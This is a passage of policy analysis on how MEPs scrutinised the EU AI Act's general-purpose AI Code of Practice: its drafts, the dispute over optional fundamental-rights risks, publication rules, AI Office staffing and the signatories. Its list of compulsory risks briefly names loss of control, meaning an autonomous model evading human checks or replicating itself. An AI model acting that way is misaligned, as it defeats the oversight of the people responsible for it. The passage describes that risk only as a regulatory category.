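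Van Sparrentak asked what Anthropic was doing to keep people and businesses safe in Europe as well as in the United States, and to prevent anyone from using the model as a geopolitical weapon. Greenberg described Project Glasswing, in which about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries used the company's models to look for flaws in their systems and found more than 10,000 in the first month. His answer on security was substantial, but on geopolitics he said only that Anthropic would keep working with the US government towards a predictable framework. Van Sparrentak told Politico afterwards that Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe".

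### What MEPs learned about staffing

On 27 January 2025, Andreas Schwab, the chair of the DMA group, called on the Commission to hire more people to match the lawyers of the big platforms. Benifei complained about transparency, not staffing, though journalists sometimes treat that day's reports as an early warning that the AI Office was short of people.

Staffing figures for the AI Office first appeared outside Parliament. The news site Transformer reported in *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* that the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. The office had hired specialists from Google and the UK's AI Security Institute for its safety unit, but Transformer singled out the posts of head of that unit and lead scientific adviser as a problem. In December 2025 the Commission told the member states that the omnibus would require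 53 more full-time posts because the AI Office would also supervise some AI systems. The Commission could fill 15 of them by moving existing staff, according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU. The figures came from the proposal's financial statement.

According to Keuten, Benifei told the national parliamentarians in April 2026 that Europe had trouble both hiring and keeping experts, and that the omnibus would strengthen the AI Office considerably. The same month, Politico reported that some officials in the AI Office thought it was understaffed and too low in the Commission's hierarchy to handle a major crisis.

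Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Conservatives and Reformists, asked in a written question how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on them. Virkkunen replied in June 2026 that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen also said that ENISA supported the Commission and that requests for information and access would become mandatory in August.

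Virkkunen's answer to Müller's first question gave MEPs a number they can compare with later ones. His second question is harder to answer with a headcount. Forty people may be plenty to read the safety reports of a dozen companies but far too few to test their models independently. To judge whether forty was enough, MEPs would have needed to know how many models the unit expected to examine and how deeply.

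### Invited guests and closed meetings

Questioning works best when the person who answers is also responsible for the decision. The AI Office and the chairs shared responsibility for the code, which made it hard to establish who should answer for what. The AI Office had selected the chairs, who were independent experts, but left the writing to them, and Parliament could not dismiss them. If MEPs objected to a measure, the AI Office could point to the chairs' independence, and the chairs could reply that the Commission would decide whether the code was adequate. Benifei responded in April 2025 by blaming the Commission for the draft. That made political sense, since the Commission has to answer to Parliament, but it was a little unfair because the chairs had written the text.

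The chairs' independence had a purpose, though. The providers wanted a light code, many MEPs and civil society groups wanted a strict one, and the US government wanted none. Chairs who had to answer to a parliamentary committee might have written whatever its majority wanted, and it is far from clear that the majority in spring 2025 would have wanted a stricter text.

There is also a reasonable case for closed meetings. Officials can admit doubts about a draft without a company quoting them in a later dispute. They can explain why talks with a developer have stalled, which Sioli could hardly do in front of journalists in May 2026. Discussing a model's ability to break into computer systems may involve details that should stay private. Members also behave differently without an audience. In an open debate each political group gets a few minutes, and several speakers on 6 May used theirs to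 make statements instead of asking questions. A smaller group that meets every month can ask follow-up questions.

These arguments are strongest for investigations of particular companies and weaker for the code, because the chairs published all three drafts and discussed them with about a thousand people, many from companies with a direct interest in the result. Little in those discussions can have been too sensitive for a short public summary. The Belgian report on the April 2026 exchange is a workable model. It names the MEPs and identifies the national members only by their parliament, but records what each asked and what the co-chairs replied.

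## The March 2025 letter on risks made voluntary

MEPs made their strongest objection to the code in a letter. On 25 March 2025, two weeks after the chairs published the code's third draft, eight people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. They objected that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had suddenly become "entirely voluntary" for the companies behind the most capable models. Meyer (2025) published the full text the next day in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*.

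The negotiators described the draft's effect fairly well, but their legal argument is weaker because they left out a phrase the chairs had relied on from the Act's definition of systemic risk.

### The two lists in the third draft

The Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the code must help them identify those risks. Under the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a company that signed would begin by "selecting" risks, and most of its later work would apply only to those. For each selected risk, it would describe at least one scenario in which the model caused harm, estimate the harm's likelihood and severity, and compare the result with limits it had set in advance. It would have to reduce any risk that was too high.

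Every company that signed for a model with systemic risk had to select four risks:

- Cyber offence: the model could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems, for example by finding vulnerabilities automatically.
- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: the model could make such weapons much easier to develop or use.
- Harmful manipulation: the model could distort people's decisions, especially over long conversations, and cause significant harm on a large scale.
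- Loss of control: people could become unable to oversee an autonomous model, for example because it evades their checks or replicates itself.

A second list contained other risks "for potential consideration". Some concerned public health and safety, such as major accidents and damage to critical infrastructure. Others concerned fundamental rights: freedom of expression, non-discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. The rest concerned society as a whole, including democratic processes, the environment, financial stability and false or hateful content.

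Strictly speaking, the second list was not voluntary. Under the code, a company "shall additionally select" any listed risk that was specific to its model's high-impact capabilities and that it could reasonably foresee the model posing. The company also had to explain its selection to the AI Office in a report on the model. According to the preamble, a gap in the code did not release companies from their duty under the Act.

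But the company would decide whether a risk met the condition, and the chairs weakened their own rule in a note on the changes from the second draft, where they described these as risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". A company that read this could reasonably think it had a choice.

For the four compulsory risks, a company also had to define measurable levels of risk in advance, including at least one that it would consider unacceptable. These levels, called tiers, are the nearest thing in the draft to red lines. The chairs made tiers optional for all other risks because participants had said they might not always be appropriate. So even a company that chose to assess discrimination would not have had to define any tiers for it.

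According to Meyer, companies had to consider large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk under both of the first two drafts. The first also listed large-scale disinformation, and the second covered large-scale manipulation that threatened fundamental rights or democratic values, such as interference in elections. The code had two tiers of risk from the start, but Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) point out in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* that the lower tier changed from "additional" to "optional" and that discrimination was moved into it.

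The Commission also changed its own explanation of the law. In December 2024, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, gave "harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale" as an example of systemic risk. The AI Office updated the page when the third draft came out. The new version, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, kept weapons and loss of control as examples but dropped discrimination and disinformation, although the Act had not changed. These were only examples, but their removal suggests that the AI Office had moved in the same direction as the chairs before the negotiators complained.

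### The eight signatories

Five of the signatories were sitting MEPs: Benifei, Axel Voss (European People's Party, Germany), Svenja Hahn (Renew, Germany), and Kim van Sparrentak and Sergey Lagodinsky of the Greens. Two others had left Parliament: Deirdre Clune (European People's Party, Ireland) and Petar Vitanov (S&D, Bulgaria). Benifei had been a rapporteur on the Act, and the other six had been shadow rapporteurs. The eighth signatory, Carme Artigas, had led the negotiations for the Council while Spain held its presidency.

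DutchNews.nl's *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations* refers to seven MEPs, which is correct only if the two former members are counted, and it does not mention Artigas. Benifei's co-rapporteur, Dragoș Tudorache, is not among the names. He had left Parliament by then, but that alone does not explain his absence, because Clune and Vitanov had left too.

De La Feld (2025) notes in *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* that the signatories came from the four political groups that had pushed for the Act. Nobody from The Left or from the groups to the right of the European People's Party signed. Still, the coalition was broad enough that the letter would have been hard to dismiss as a complaint from one side of Parliament.

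Artigas's signature probably mattered most, because it meant that negotiators from both the Council and Parliament backed the claim that a voluntary approach "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement". The eight signed as "representatives of the co-legislators", but Artigas was out of office and could not speak for the 27 governments that had approved the text. A court would start with the wording of the Act and give much less weight to the negotiators' memories.

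### Testing the argument against the Act

The negotiators wrote that, under Article 1, the Act's "entire purpose" is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and the environment. This overstates the article, which also lists improving the internal market and supporting innovation as aims. The chairs cited all of these aims in their preamble. Article 1 makes it hard to justify treating fundamental rights as optional in any part of the Act, but it does not specify which risks a model developer should test for. The co-legislators placed much of the Act's protection of rights in the chapters on AI systems.

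The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) is more specific. It has three parts:

1. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
2. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
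3. The risk must be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", which runs from the developer to the companies that build on its model and their customers.

The negotiators quoted the list of protected interests in the second part and called the trilogue agreement "crystal clear". They left out the first part, which the chairs had used to shorten the list. Civil society groups then relied on the negotiators' letter in a joint letter of their own, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). They told Virkkunen that the negotiators had confirmed that the chairs' reading was flawed, although the negotiators had not discussed the phrase behind that reading.

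How much the omission damages their case depends on what "specific" means. On a narrow reading, a risk counts only if it arises because a model is more capable than earlier models. Help with designing a pathogen fits, since weaker models can offer little. Discrimination does not fit easily, because small and old models discriminate too. On a wider reading, a risk also counts if advanced capabilities make it considerably worse or different in kind, even though weaker models pose some version of it.

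The wider reading seems better. The co-legislators named fundamental rights in the definition, and those words would have almost no effect if hardly any risk to those rights could meet the first condition. But this reading still requires some link to advanced capabilities, so it does not fully support the negotiators' conclusion that providers must assess every risk to fundamental rights. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission acknowledges in its guidance.

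Recital 110 gives the negotiators their best textual support. It lists effects on democratic processes and "the dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content" among the systemic risks that models could pose. It also mentions harmful bias, discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy. Recitals explain a law's articles and cannot override them, but this one shows that the co-legislators had such risks in mind.

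Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues explain that the recital deliberately follows, almost entirely, a passage in the Hiroshima code of conduct, an international text for developers of advanced AI. Caroli advised Benifei in Parliament for ten years, so she was well placed to know this, but she is also close to one side of the dispute. The origin helps the negotiators because it shows that the list was deliberate. It also helps explain why the recital fits the definition so badly. The Hiroshima code commits organisations to "devote attention" to these risks and does not use the AI Act's definition.

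The negotiators answered the chairs' argument indirectly. They criticised the draft for confusing how a model comes to be classed as having systemic risk with which risks its provider must then address. They argued that once a model is classed this way, whether for its capabilities or for its reach, the provider must address all the systemic risks it poses.

They were right that the Act treats these as separate steps, in Articles 51 and 55. But the chairs had not needed to take their condition from the classification rules, because it is part of the definition of systemic risk, which also applies at the second step.

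The objection is stronger for a model that the Commission has designated because of how many people use it. Article 3(65) refers to the capabilities of general-purpose AI models, in the plural, but the chairs' draft required a further risk to be specific to the capabilities of the particular model under assessment. If such a model were less capable than its best competitors, its provider could argue that no risk on the second list would ever qualify.

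Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues give R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a realistic example. DeepSeek says it trained R1 with less computing power than the Act's threshold, but the Commission could still designate the model on the basis of its users. They argue that DeepSeek could then have signed the code without having to address the bias and disinformation that researchers had found in R1.

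The negotiators then drew an analogy with the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. They argued that once a model is in the systemic-risk class, its risks are significant by nature and need no "further narrowing". The comparison shows that such a system is workable, but not that the AI Act contains one, because the DSA has no equivalent of the AI Act's phrase about high-impact capabilities. The co-legislators adopted the DSA first and could have copied its approach, but they wrote a different definition.

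Finally, the negotiators cited case law under which only the legislature may settle a law's essential elements, but it is uncertain whether this principle can be used against a voluntary code. They could have argued more simply from the European Commission's question-and-answer guidance, which states that the code should not define key concepts from the Act. The chairs came close to defining systemic risk when they put discrimination on the optional list and manipulation on the compulsory one.

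### The case for a short list

The chairs said some of the risks they had moved were serious but "better addressed" through the Act's rules on AI systems, data protection law, the DSA and the Digital Markets Act. There is a good practical argument for this. Testers can check whether a model helps people build a biological weapon by comparing how far novices get with and without the model. They then learn something about the model that holds wherever people use it.

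Many risks to rights depend much more on the setting. Whether a model treats job applicants unfairly depends on the question, the language, the documents it receives and the software around it. A company could get a respectable score on a standard bias test and still learn little about what happens when a bank or an employer uses the model. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers, had raised this problem in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the first draft. It warned that an "entirely model-level context-agnostic approach" might badly handle the risks with the most evidence behind them.

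Rights also conflict. A company that has to reduce the risk of false political content must decide what is false and how much of it to tolerate, and it may restrict legitimate speech in the process. The negotiators themselves worried about providers adopting "more extreme political positions", so asking those providers to judge what threatens democracy is not obviously safe.

The chairs also needed companies to sign the code. They wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on a type of safety framework that many companies already used, according to their explanatory note, as quoted in CDT's joint letter. A demanding code would have protected no one if companies had all refused to sign it, though providers would still have had their duties under the Act.

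The negotiators' likely reply can be inferred from what their supporters wrote. The most detailed account is *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the Centre for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation. It finds gaps in each of the other laws. The Act's strictest rules on AI systems apply only to high-risk uses, so a product can contain a systemic-risk model and fall outside them. The DSA covers a model developer only if it also runs a very large platform or search engine. The Digital Markets Act applies to designated gatekeepers and does not require any assessment of fundamental rights. Data protection authorities were still working out case by case how their rules apply to models.

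Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, compared models to car engines. Regulators set safety standards for an engine instead of separately checking every type of vehicle that contains it. The analogy works for defects in the model itself but less well for harms caused by how a customer uses the model, and discrimination can have either cause.

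The chairs' own draft weakens their case on measurement. It put harmful manipulation on the compulsory list, although manipulation depends on the setting at least as much as discrimination does. The chairs allowed companies to use qualitative estimates where numbers were inadequate, and required tests to take account of the AI systems into which others could foreseeably build the model. A company able to assess manipulation with these methods could have made a reasonable attempt to assess discrimination too.

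There is also some evidence that discrimination can meet the condition about capabilities. CDT cites research on how language models respond to African-American English. Larger models processed the dialect better than smaller ones, but their output could also be more prejudiced against the people who used it. If that holds more widely, some forms of bias grow with capability. However, this is one line of research on one American dialect, and the chairs could fairly have asked for more evidence before making the assessment compulsory for everyone.

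### A model that discriminates in hiring

Suppose a developer releases a model with systemic risk, and dozens of small software firms use it to rank job applications. The model gives lower scores to applicants whose cover letters contain phrases common among immigrants, even when they are as qualified as other applicants. Neither the developer nor the firms intended this.

Under the third draft, the developer would have had to select discrimination only if the risk was both reasonably foreseeable and specific to its model's high-impact capabilities. The risk was almost certainly foreseeable, because the draft named non-discrimination on the second list and "discriminatory bias" among the possible sources of systemic risk. But the developer could have answered that the risk was not specific to those capabilities, since older models and even simple keyword filters also treat applicants unfairly,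 and left it out.

The developer would have had to explain this choice to the AI Office, but not to work out how the harm might occur, test for it or set a limit. An outside assessor would probably not have caught the problem, because CDT notes that assessors had to examine only the risks the developer had identified. A more cautious developer could have looked at the research on dialect, concluded that its model's fluency made the bias worse, and selected the risk. Two companies with the same model could have reached opposite conclusions and both claimed to follow the code.

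The responsibility would then have passed to the firms selling the recruitment software. Their products are high-risk systems under the Act, so the firms have to manage risks to fundamental rights. CDT argues that this duty covers only risks a firm can reasonably reduce through the design of its own system or by providing technical information, and a small firm can't retrain someone else's model. That is a little too pessimistic, since the firm can test its product, adjust it or switch to another model. But it would have to find the bias first, and the draft did not require the model's developer to tell it about any measures for detecting bias in the training data. The chairs relied on the high-risk rules to deal with such cases, but the omnibus has since delayed those rules.

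On the negotiators' reading, the developer had to go beyond the second question and assess the risk of discrimination before release, because its model was in the systemic-risk class and discrimination is a risk to fundamental rights. It might have given the model pairs of applications, in several languages, that differed only in style or in the applicant's name, and compared the scores. If the scores clearly differed, the developer would have had to reduce the difference, perhaps through further training, and check whether the change worked.

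This would not have settled everything, because the negotiators did not explain how large a difference would be unacceptable, and a developer cannot test every job, language and prompt. They also did not discuss the requirement that a risk can spread at scale, even though it supports their argument. An applicant can try elsewhere if one employer uses a biased tool, but if dozens of tools rest on the same model, the applicant may get the same low score everywhere. None of the employers will see the pattern, which the developer is much better placed to find.

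### The response from the Commission and the chairs

The Commission did not defend the draft in public. A spokesperson told Meyer that it would respond to the letter in due course and that, on whether to approve the code, it "reserves its position at this stage pending the final draft". This was procedurally correct, but it let the Commission avoid saying whether it agreed with the chairs, even though the AI Office had already removed discrimination and disinformation from its own examples.

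Marietje Schaake, one of the chairs and a former MEP, noted the negotiators' suggestions for improving the text and said the chairs looked forward to further discussion with everyone involved. She did not say whether she accepted the negotiators' reading of the law.

Benifei suspected political pressure. The Trump administration was attacking European technology rules at the time, and Benifei told Meyer it would be "very naive" to think that concessions on the code would satisfy it. De La Feld reports that the press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process on 2 April, complaining of industry's "exorbitant" weight in it. This does not prove that the chairs gave in to the Trump administration or to the companies. They had received 336 submissions on the second draft and gave legal and practical reasons for their changes. But the phrase about high-impact capabilities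 was already in the Act when they wrote the first two drafts, and they had not used it to make assessing discrimination optional, so something other than the law changed their minds between December and March.

The Commission later came closer to the chairs' view of the definition. On its page about the final code, last updated in July 2026, it describes systemic risk as "specific to high-impact capabilities", the phrase missing from the letter.

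On the day they sent the letter, Benifei and other former negotiators also met the AI Office's experts. Benifei thought afterwards that the experts had taken the objections seriously and that there was "space for improvement" in the weeks ahead. The final code brought fundamental rights back into the types of risk that companies must consider when they identify systemic risks, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

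## The final code and the July 2025 questions

The code's chairs gave the negotiators about half of what they had asked for in March. The final code of 10 July 2025 requires companies to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks, though companies can still decide that none of those risks is systemic. The provisions on publication moved further from what MEPs wanted, and several MEPs protested again the day before the code came out. A week after that protest, the working group's co-chairs urged every provider to sign the code.

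### From the third draft to the final text

The final Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), has ten commitments where the third draft had sixteen. The chairs merged some that overlapped, so the lower number doesn't by itself mean weaker rules. These are the main differences on the disputed points:

| Point | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
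| Risks to assess in every case | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; loss of control | The same four |
| Other risks, such as discrimination | Company selects a risk if it is foreseeable and specific to its model's high-impact capabilities | Company lists possible risks of five types, including fundamental rights, then decides which are systemic |
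| Publication | Safety frameworks, and model reports or summaries of them, where necessary to assess and reduce risk | Summaries of both, where necessary, with an exemption for some models |
| Outside checks before release | Independent risk assessment, including tests of the model | Independent tests of the model |
| Piracy websites | "Reasonable efforts" to keep crawlers away | Crawlers must exclude them |
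| Datasets from third parties | "Reasonable efforts" to learn whether the collector's crawlers obeyed robots.txt | No commitment |

The four compulsory risks stayed the same, but the chairs rewrote the description of harmful manipulation. The March version covered distorting people's behaviour so that they make a harmful decision. The final version also covers distorting their beliefs, and the chairs added that such capabilities "could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights". A company therefore has to consider, for every model with systemic risk, whether someone could use it to mislead voters on a large scale. The new wording restores part of what the second draft contained.

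For all other risks, a signatory now starts by listing those that its model could pose and that might be systemic. It must work from the five types of risk in the Act's definition and from a set of examples that includes non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and democratic processes. It must also consider past incidents and information from the AI Office. It then analyses the nature and sources of each risk, decides which ones are systemic, and tests for and mitigates only those.

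The chairs kept the condition that had caused the dispute in March, which is that a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. The final code lists it first among three "essential characteristics" of such a risk. The chairs did correct one flaw by making the condition refer to the capabilities of general-purpose models in general, as the Act does, instead of those of the particular model under assessment.

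The developer whose model marks down job applicants for phrases common among immigrants would now have to put discrimination on its list of risks. It would consider whether the risk grows with the model's capabilities and number of users, two factors that Samwald and colleagues name as relevant. It could still conclude that older models discriminate too and assess the risk no further. The AI Office could ask for a record of that decision and compare it with the research on dialect. Dismissing a listed risk is harder to defend than never having considered it, but the gain is modest because the third draft had also required companies to explain their selection.

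#### Publication and outside checks

The chairs wrote in their notes on the third draft, published by the European Commission, that the second draft had required companies to publish their safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions. A framework describes how a company manages systemic risk in general, and a model report describes what the company found for one model. The third draft required publication only where it was necessary to assess and reduce systemic risk. CDT objected that this made "non-disclosure the default", although it had read the second draft as only encouraging publication.

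The final code keeps the condition but requires companies to publish less. A company can publish a summary of its framework instead of the framework itself. For a model report, high-level descriptions of the results and safety measures are enough, whereas the third draft also mentioned the assessment method and the reasons for releasing the model. The third draft let companies withhold commercial information if the harm from disclosing it was out of proportion to the benefit for society, but the final code lets them remove sensitive commercial information without making that comparison.

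The chairs explained the change in the third draft as a way to bring the code closer to the Act. Their argument had some merit, because none of the four duties in Article 55 requires publication. The AI Office still receives the unredacted framework within five business days, but MEPs have no such access. They would have relied on the published documents to check what companies were doing and whether the AI Office was asking the right questions, so Parliament lost more than the Commission did.

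The chairs also widened an exemption. In the third draft, a company could reuse the risk analysis of an earlier model for a new one derived directly from it. In that draft, they warned that defining similar models too broadly could open a "big loop-hole", and asked for critical feedback. Under the final code, the new model no longer has to derive from the earlier one. It can qualify as "similarly safe or safer" if it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and the company foresees no materially different risk. The earlier model may have been on the market before the code came out, provided the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable.

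A model that qualifies needs no outside testing, and its developer does not have to publish a summary of its report. The exemption should matter little for the most capable new models, since they usually score higher than their predecessors, but it could matter a good deal for the cheaper and often more widely used models that companies release alongside them.

Other models still need independent testers, which the working group had pressed for since December 2024. But under the final code outsiders test the model, whereas under the third draft they would have assessed its systemic risks. A company that searches early and finds no qualified tester can go ahead without one if it accounts for the added uncertainty.

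MEPs could fairly complain that the chairs weakened provisions on risk, but the chairs also made some rules stricter. Companies must keep their records on serious incidents for at least five years instead of three, and most technical documentation for ten years after a model's release instead of one year after its retirement. The final code drops a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who report risks to the AI Office, and instead covers whistleblowing in a measure on "healthy risk culture".

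#### Copyright

The final code's copyright chapter has five measures, down from six in the third draft. Signatories still need a copyright policy and someone responsible for it. Their crawlers must respect paywalls and robots.txt, and rightsholders can still complain when a signatory breaks its commitments.

The missing measure concerned datasets that a company gets from someone else. The second draft would have committed companies to making reasonable efforts to assess whether such datasets complied with copyright law, according to *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, by the law firm Slaughter and May. The third draft reduced this to finding out whether the crawlers used to collect the data had obeyed robots.txt. The final code contains neither check. A company can therefore avoid some of the code's rules on web crawling by buying or downloading a dataset made by others,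 although copyright law still applies.

Rightsholders did gain a stricter rule on piracy. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* notes that companies must now exclude infringing sites, whereas under an earlier draft they only had to make reasonable efforts to do so.

### The questions of 9 July

On 9 July, a day before the code came out, MEPs from several groups sent the Commission written questions. *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers* (Bertuzzi, 2025) quotes their complaint about the "last-minute removal of key areas", such as public transparency, and about weaker provisions on assessing and reducing risk. The MEPs included Benifei, Voss, Lagodinsky and van Sparrentak, who had all signed the March letter, and McNamara, who had not. According to IAPP, Voss posted a letter on LinkedIn in which he said they still thought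 the code narrowed the Act and created legal uncertainty.

The MEPs also objected to the procedure, asking how the Commission could consider due process safeguarded if it had not consulted Parliament on such significant changes, while most providers had "reportedly" received the full text of the final draft.

The Commission had no legal duty to consult Parliament, since Article 56 gives it no role. The chairs had also had some contact with Parliament. Their third draft listed meetings with its representatives as part of the drafting process, and the working group had met as recently as 17 June. Providers had a practical claim to see the text early, because the code would be of little use if they refused to sign it. But if the chairs or the Commission wanted last comments on the whole text, it is hard to see why they should have sought them only from the companies the code was meant to bind.

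The published drafts confirm only part of the complaint about late changes. The largest cut to the provisions on publication came between the second draft and the third, which was made public in March, four months before the final code. Smaller cuts followed between March and July. If the MEPs were comparing the final code with an unpublished version from May or June, they may have seen larger cuts that outsiders can't check.

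#### How written questions work

Any MEP can put a written question to the Commission without a vote or a committee's support. The EU treaties oblige the Commission to reply, and Parliament's rules of procedure set a deadline of six weeks for an ordinary question and three weeks for a priority question, which needs a quick answer but no detailed research. Each MEP may ask one priority question a month. If the Commission misses the deadline, the responsible committee can put the question on its agenda, but nobody can fine the Commission or suspend its decision in the meantime.

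Parliament publishes both the question and the answer, so a question is a better way to get the Commission's position on record than a closed working group meeting, but it is a poor way to change a text that is about to appear. With a six-week deadline, the answer to an ordinary question asked on 9 July would have been due by about 20 August. The Commission declared the code adequate on 1 August and the duties began to apply the next day, so even an answer given on time could have come too late to affect either. The answer to a priority question would have been due just before the Commission's decision, but the chairs had finished their work by then.

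The March letter was better timed because the chairs still had a drafting round ahead of them. In it, Benifei and colleagues asked Virkkunen to reject the code if it did not protect society against systemic risks. By July, she would have had to reject the whole text three weeks before companies needed it, and the Commission would have had to write common rules itself or leave providers with only the Act.

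#### What the Commission thinks it can change

An MEP pointed out to the Commission that the Act requires providers to keep information on their models' energy consumption up to date, while the code seemed to exempt them in some circumstances. The MEP wanted the Commission to correct the code. The Commission later answered that it could decide only whether the code as a whole was adequate.

The MEP complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry, asked the Commission to address the concern about energy and explain why it could not assess individual parts of the code, and requested a first meeting by 20 March 2026 (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*).

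If the Commission is right, MEPs can win an argument about a particular measure and still not get it changed, unless the defect is serious enough for the whole code to be rejected. But the Commission's position is not very convincing. It can hardly judge whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 without comparing the code's parts with those duties, and it could have told the chairs that a missing part would prevent approval. The position is also convenient for the Commission, which had selected the chairs, organised the process and then had to assess the result.

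### The co-chairs' endorsement

On 16 July, a week after the questions, Benifei and McNamara welcomed the code as a "compromise that retains core protections", despite intense lobbying, time pressure and geopolitical tensions, according to MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act's code of practice* (2025). They called on all providers to sign it and apply it in full. CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* (2025) adds that they praised the code's balance on transparency, risk monitoring and fundamental rights. Their praise was generous, given that both had just complained about the removal of public transparency and the weakening of risk assessment.

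The different audiences help explain the change of tone. The questions went to the Commission, which was responsible for the process, while the statement was aimed mainly at companies. By then the text was final, so further criticism could not restore the deleted passages, but it could give a company an excuse not to sign. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reports that the big providers' signatures were still uncertain when the co-chairs called the code a necessary first layer of protection.

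Benifei had already told IAPP on 10 July that the providers' concessions left "no excuse not to uphold the Code".

The likely alternative was also worse from their point of view. Value the Markets' *EU unveils AI code of practice to help businesses comply* reports that more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral, had asked the EU to postpone the Act's rules for two years. If the code had collapsed in July, these companies would have had a much stronger case that they could not know how to comply. The co-chairs therefore asked the Commission and the member states to resist any attempt to weaken the code.

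They also said its value would depend on whether the AI Office could monitor companies and act against those that fell short. The chairs of the safety chapter agreed. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they called for the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. Almost a year later, the unit had just over 40, by Virkkunen's count.

### The signatories

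Most of the leading Western developers signed. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic had committed to do so by 30 July 2025, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, an overview of the code. The list that the Commission published at the start of August also included Amazon, IBM and some smaller companies. Mistral signed even though it had asked for the two-year delay a few weeks earlier.

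Meta refused to sign the code. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Voss and his colleagues had also complained of legal uncertainty, but they thought the code did less than the Act required.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It must show compliance with its transparency and copyright duties by other means, as Meta must for all its duties. The co-chairs had asked companies to sign the whole code, but neither they nor the Commission could require it.

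The signatures are good evidence that most of the industry found the code acceptable, but weaker evidence that the industry wrote it. A company may well have signed a text it disliked, because signing gave it some legal certainty and it would have faced closer questions if it did not sign.

### Who caused which change

MEPs tried to change the code between March and July, as did civil society organisations, rightsholders, the industry and the US government. The drafts show when the text changed, but the chairs rarely said whose comments had persuaded them, and each group had reasons to exaggerate its own influence or that of its opponents.

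#### Copyright

The dataset check is the only case with a fairly direct account of why it was dropped. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for users' rights in copyright, reports that the chair told the last plenary he was thinking of dropping the measure because all categories of stakeholders had criticised it. Companies and rightsholders had very different objections. The publishers' association STM thought the third draft watered down the duty to check datasets, and that no code would be better than that draft. Deleting the measure suited companies better than publishers, but the publishers' criticism may have helped make it easier to drop.

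Industry was unhappy with other parts of the chapter. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, told IAPP that the final rules on complaints and opt-outs had become worse. This and the stricter rule on piracy sites suggest that rightsholders had some success of their own. The French Senate also took an interest in the code, and its European affairs committee adopted the *Political Opinion on the General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) in May. Benifei claimed the copyright provisions as an achievement for MEPs, but so many others had asked for similar things that nobody can tell how much MEPs contributed.

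#### Publication and industry access

MEPs and civil society groups clearly lost the argument over publication, but the participants disagree about why. CAIDP, a policy group that joined three of the four drafting groups, told the AI Office in its comments on the third draft that the text was moving away from the Act's spirit on transparency. Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying in Brussels, argued in April 2025 that model providers had privileged access to the process. Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of 'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice'* likewise describes an "intense lobbying campaign by the digital giants".

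Nobody disputes that providers had better access, since the Commission openly gave them separate workshops with the chairs. The direction of the changes fits the claim that this access mattered but does not prove it. The chairs had a legal reason for cutting the publication duty and may have believed it. Companies that already published their frameworks also had less to gain from the cut than newcomers or more secretive rivals.

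Industry did not get everything it asked for. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called parts of the third draft overly complex and "beyond AI Act requirements", and asked the chairs to make outside assessment optional. The chairs kept the requirement, with exceptions. IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act's Provisions* (2025) reports that CCIA still complained of a "disproportionate burden" after the code was published. A lobby group has reason to complain even about a text it can accept, so this is weak evidence that the code was strict. The mixed outcome of industry's specific requests is better evidence of how strict it was.

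The US government failed to get the code withdrawn, but the threat of a trade conflict may have made the Commission or the chairs more cautious about its content. The co-chairs mentioned geopolitical tensions in their statement, and Benifei had suspected American pressure since March. Neither named a passage that changed as a result.

#### Fundamental rights

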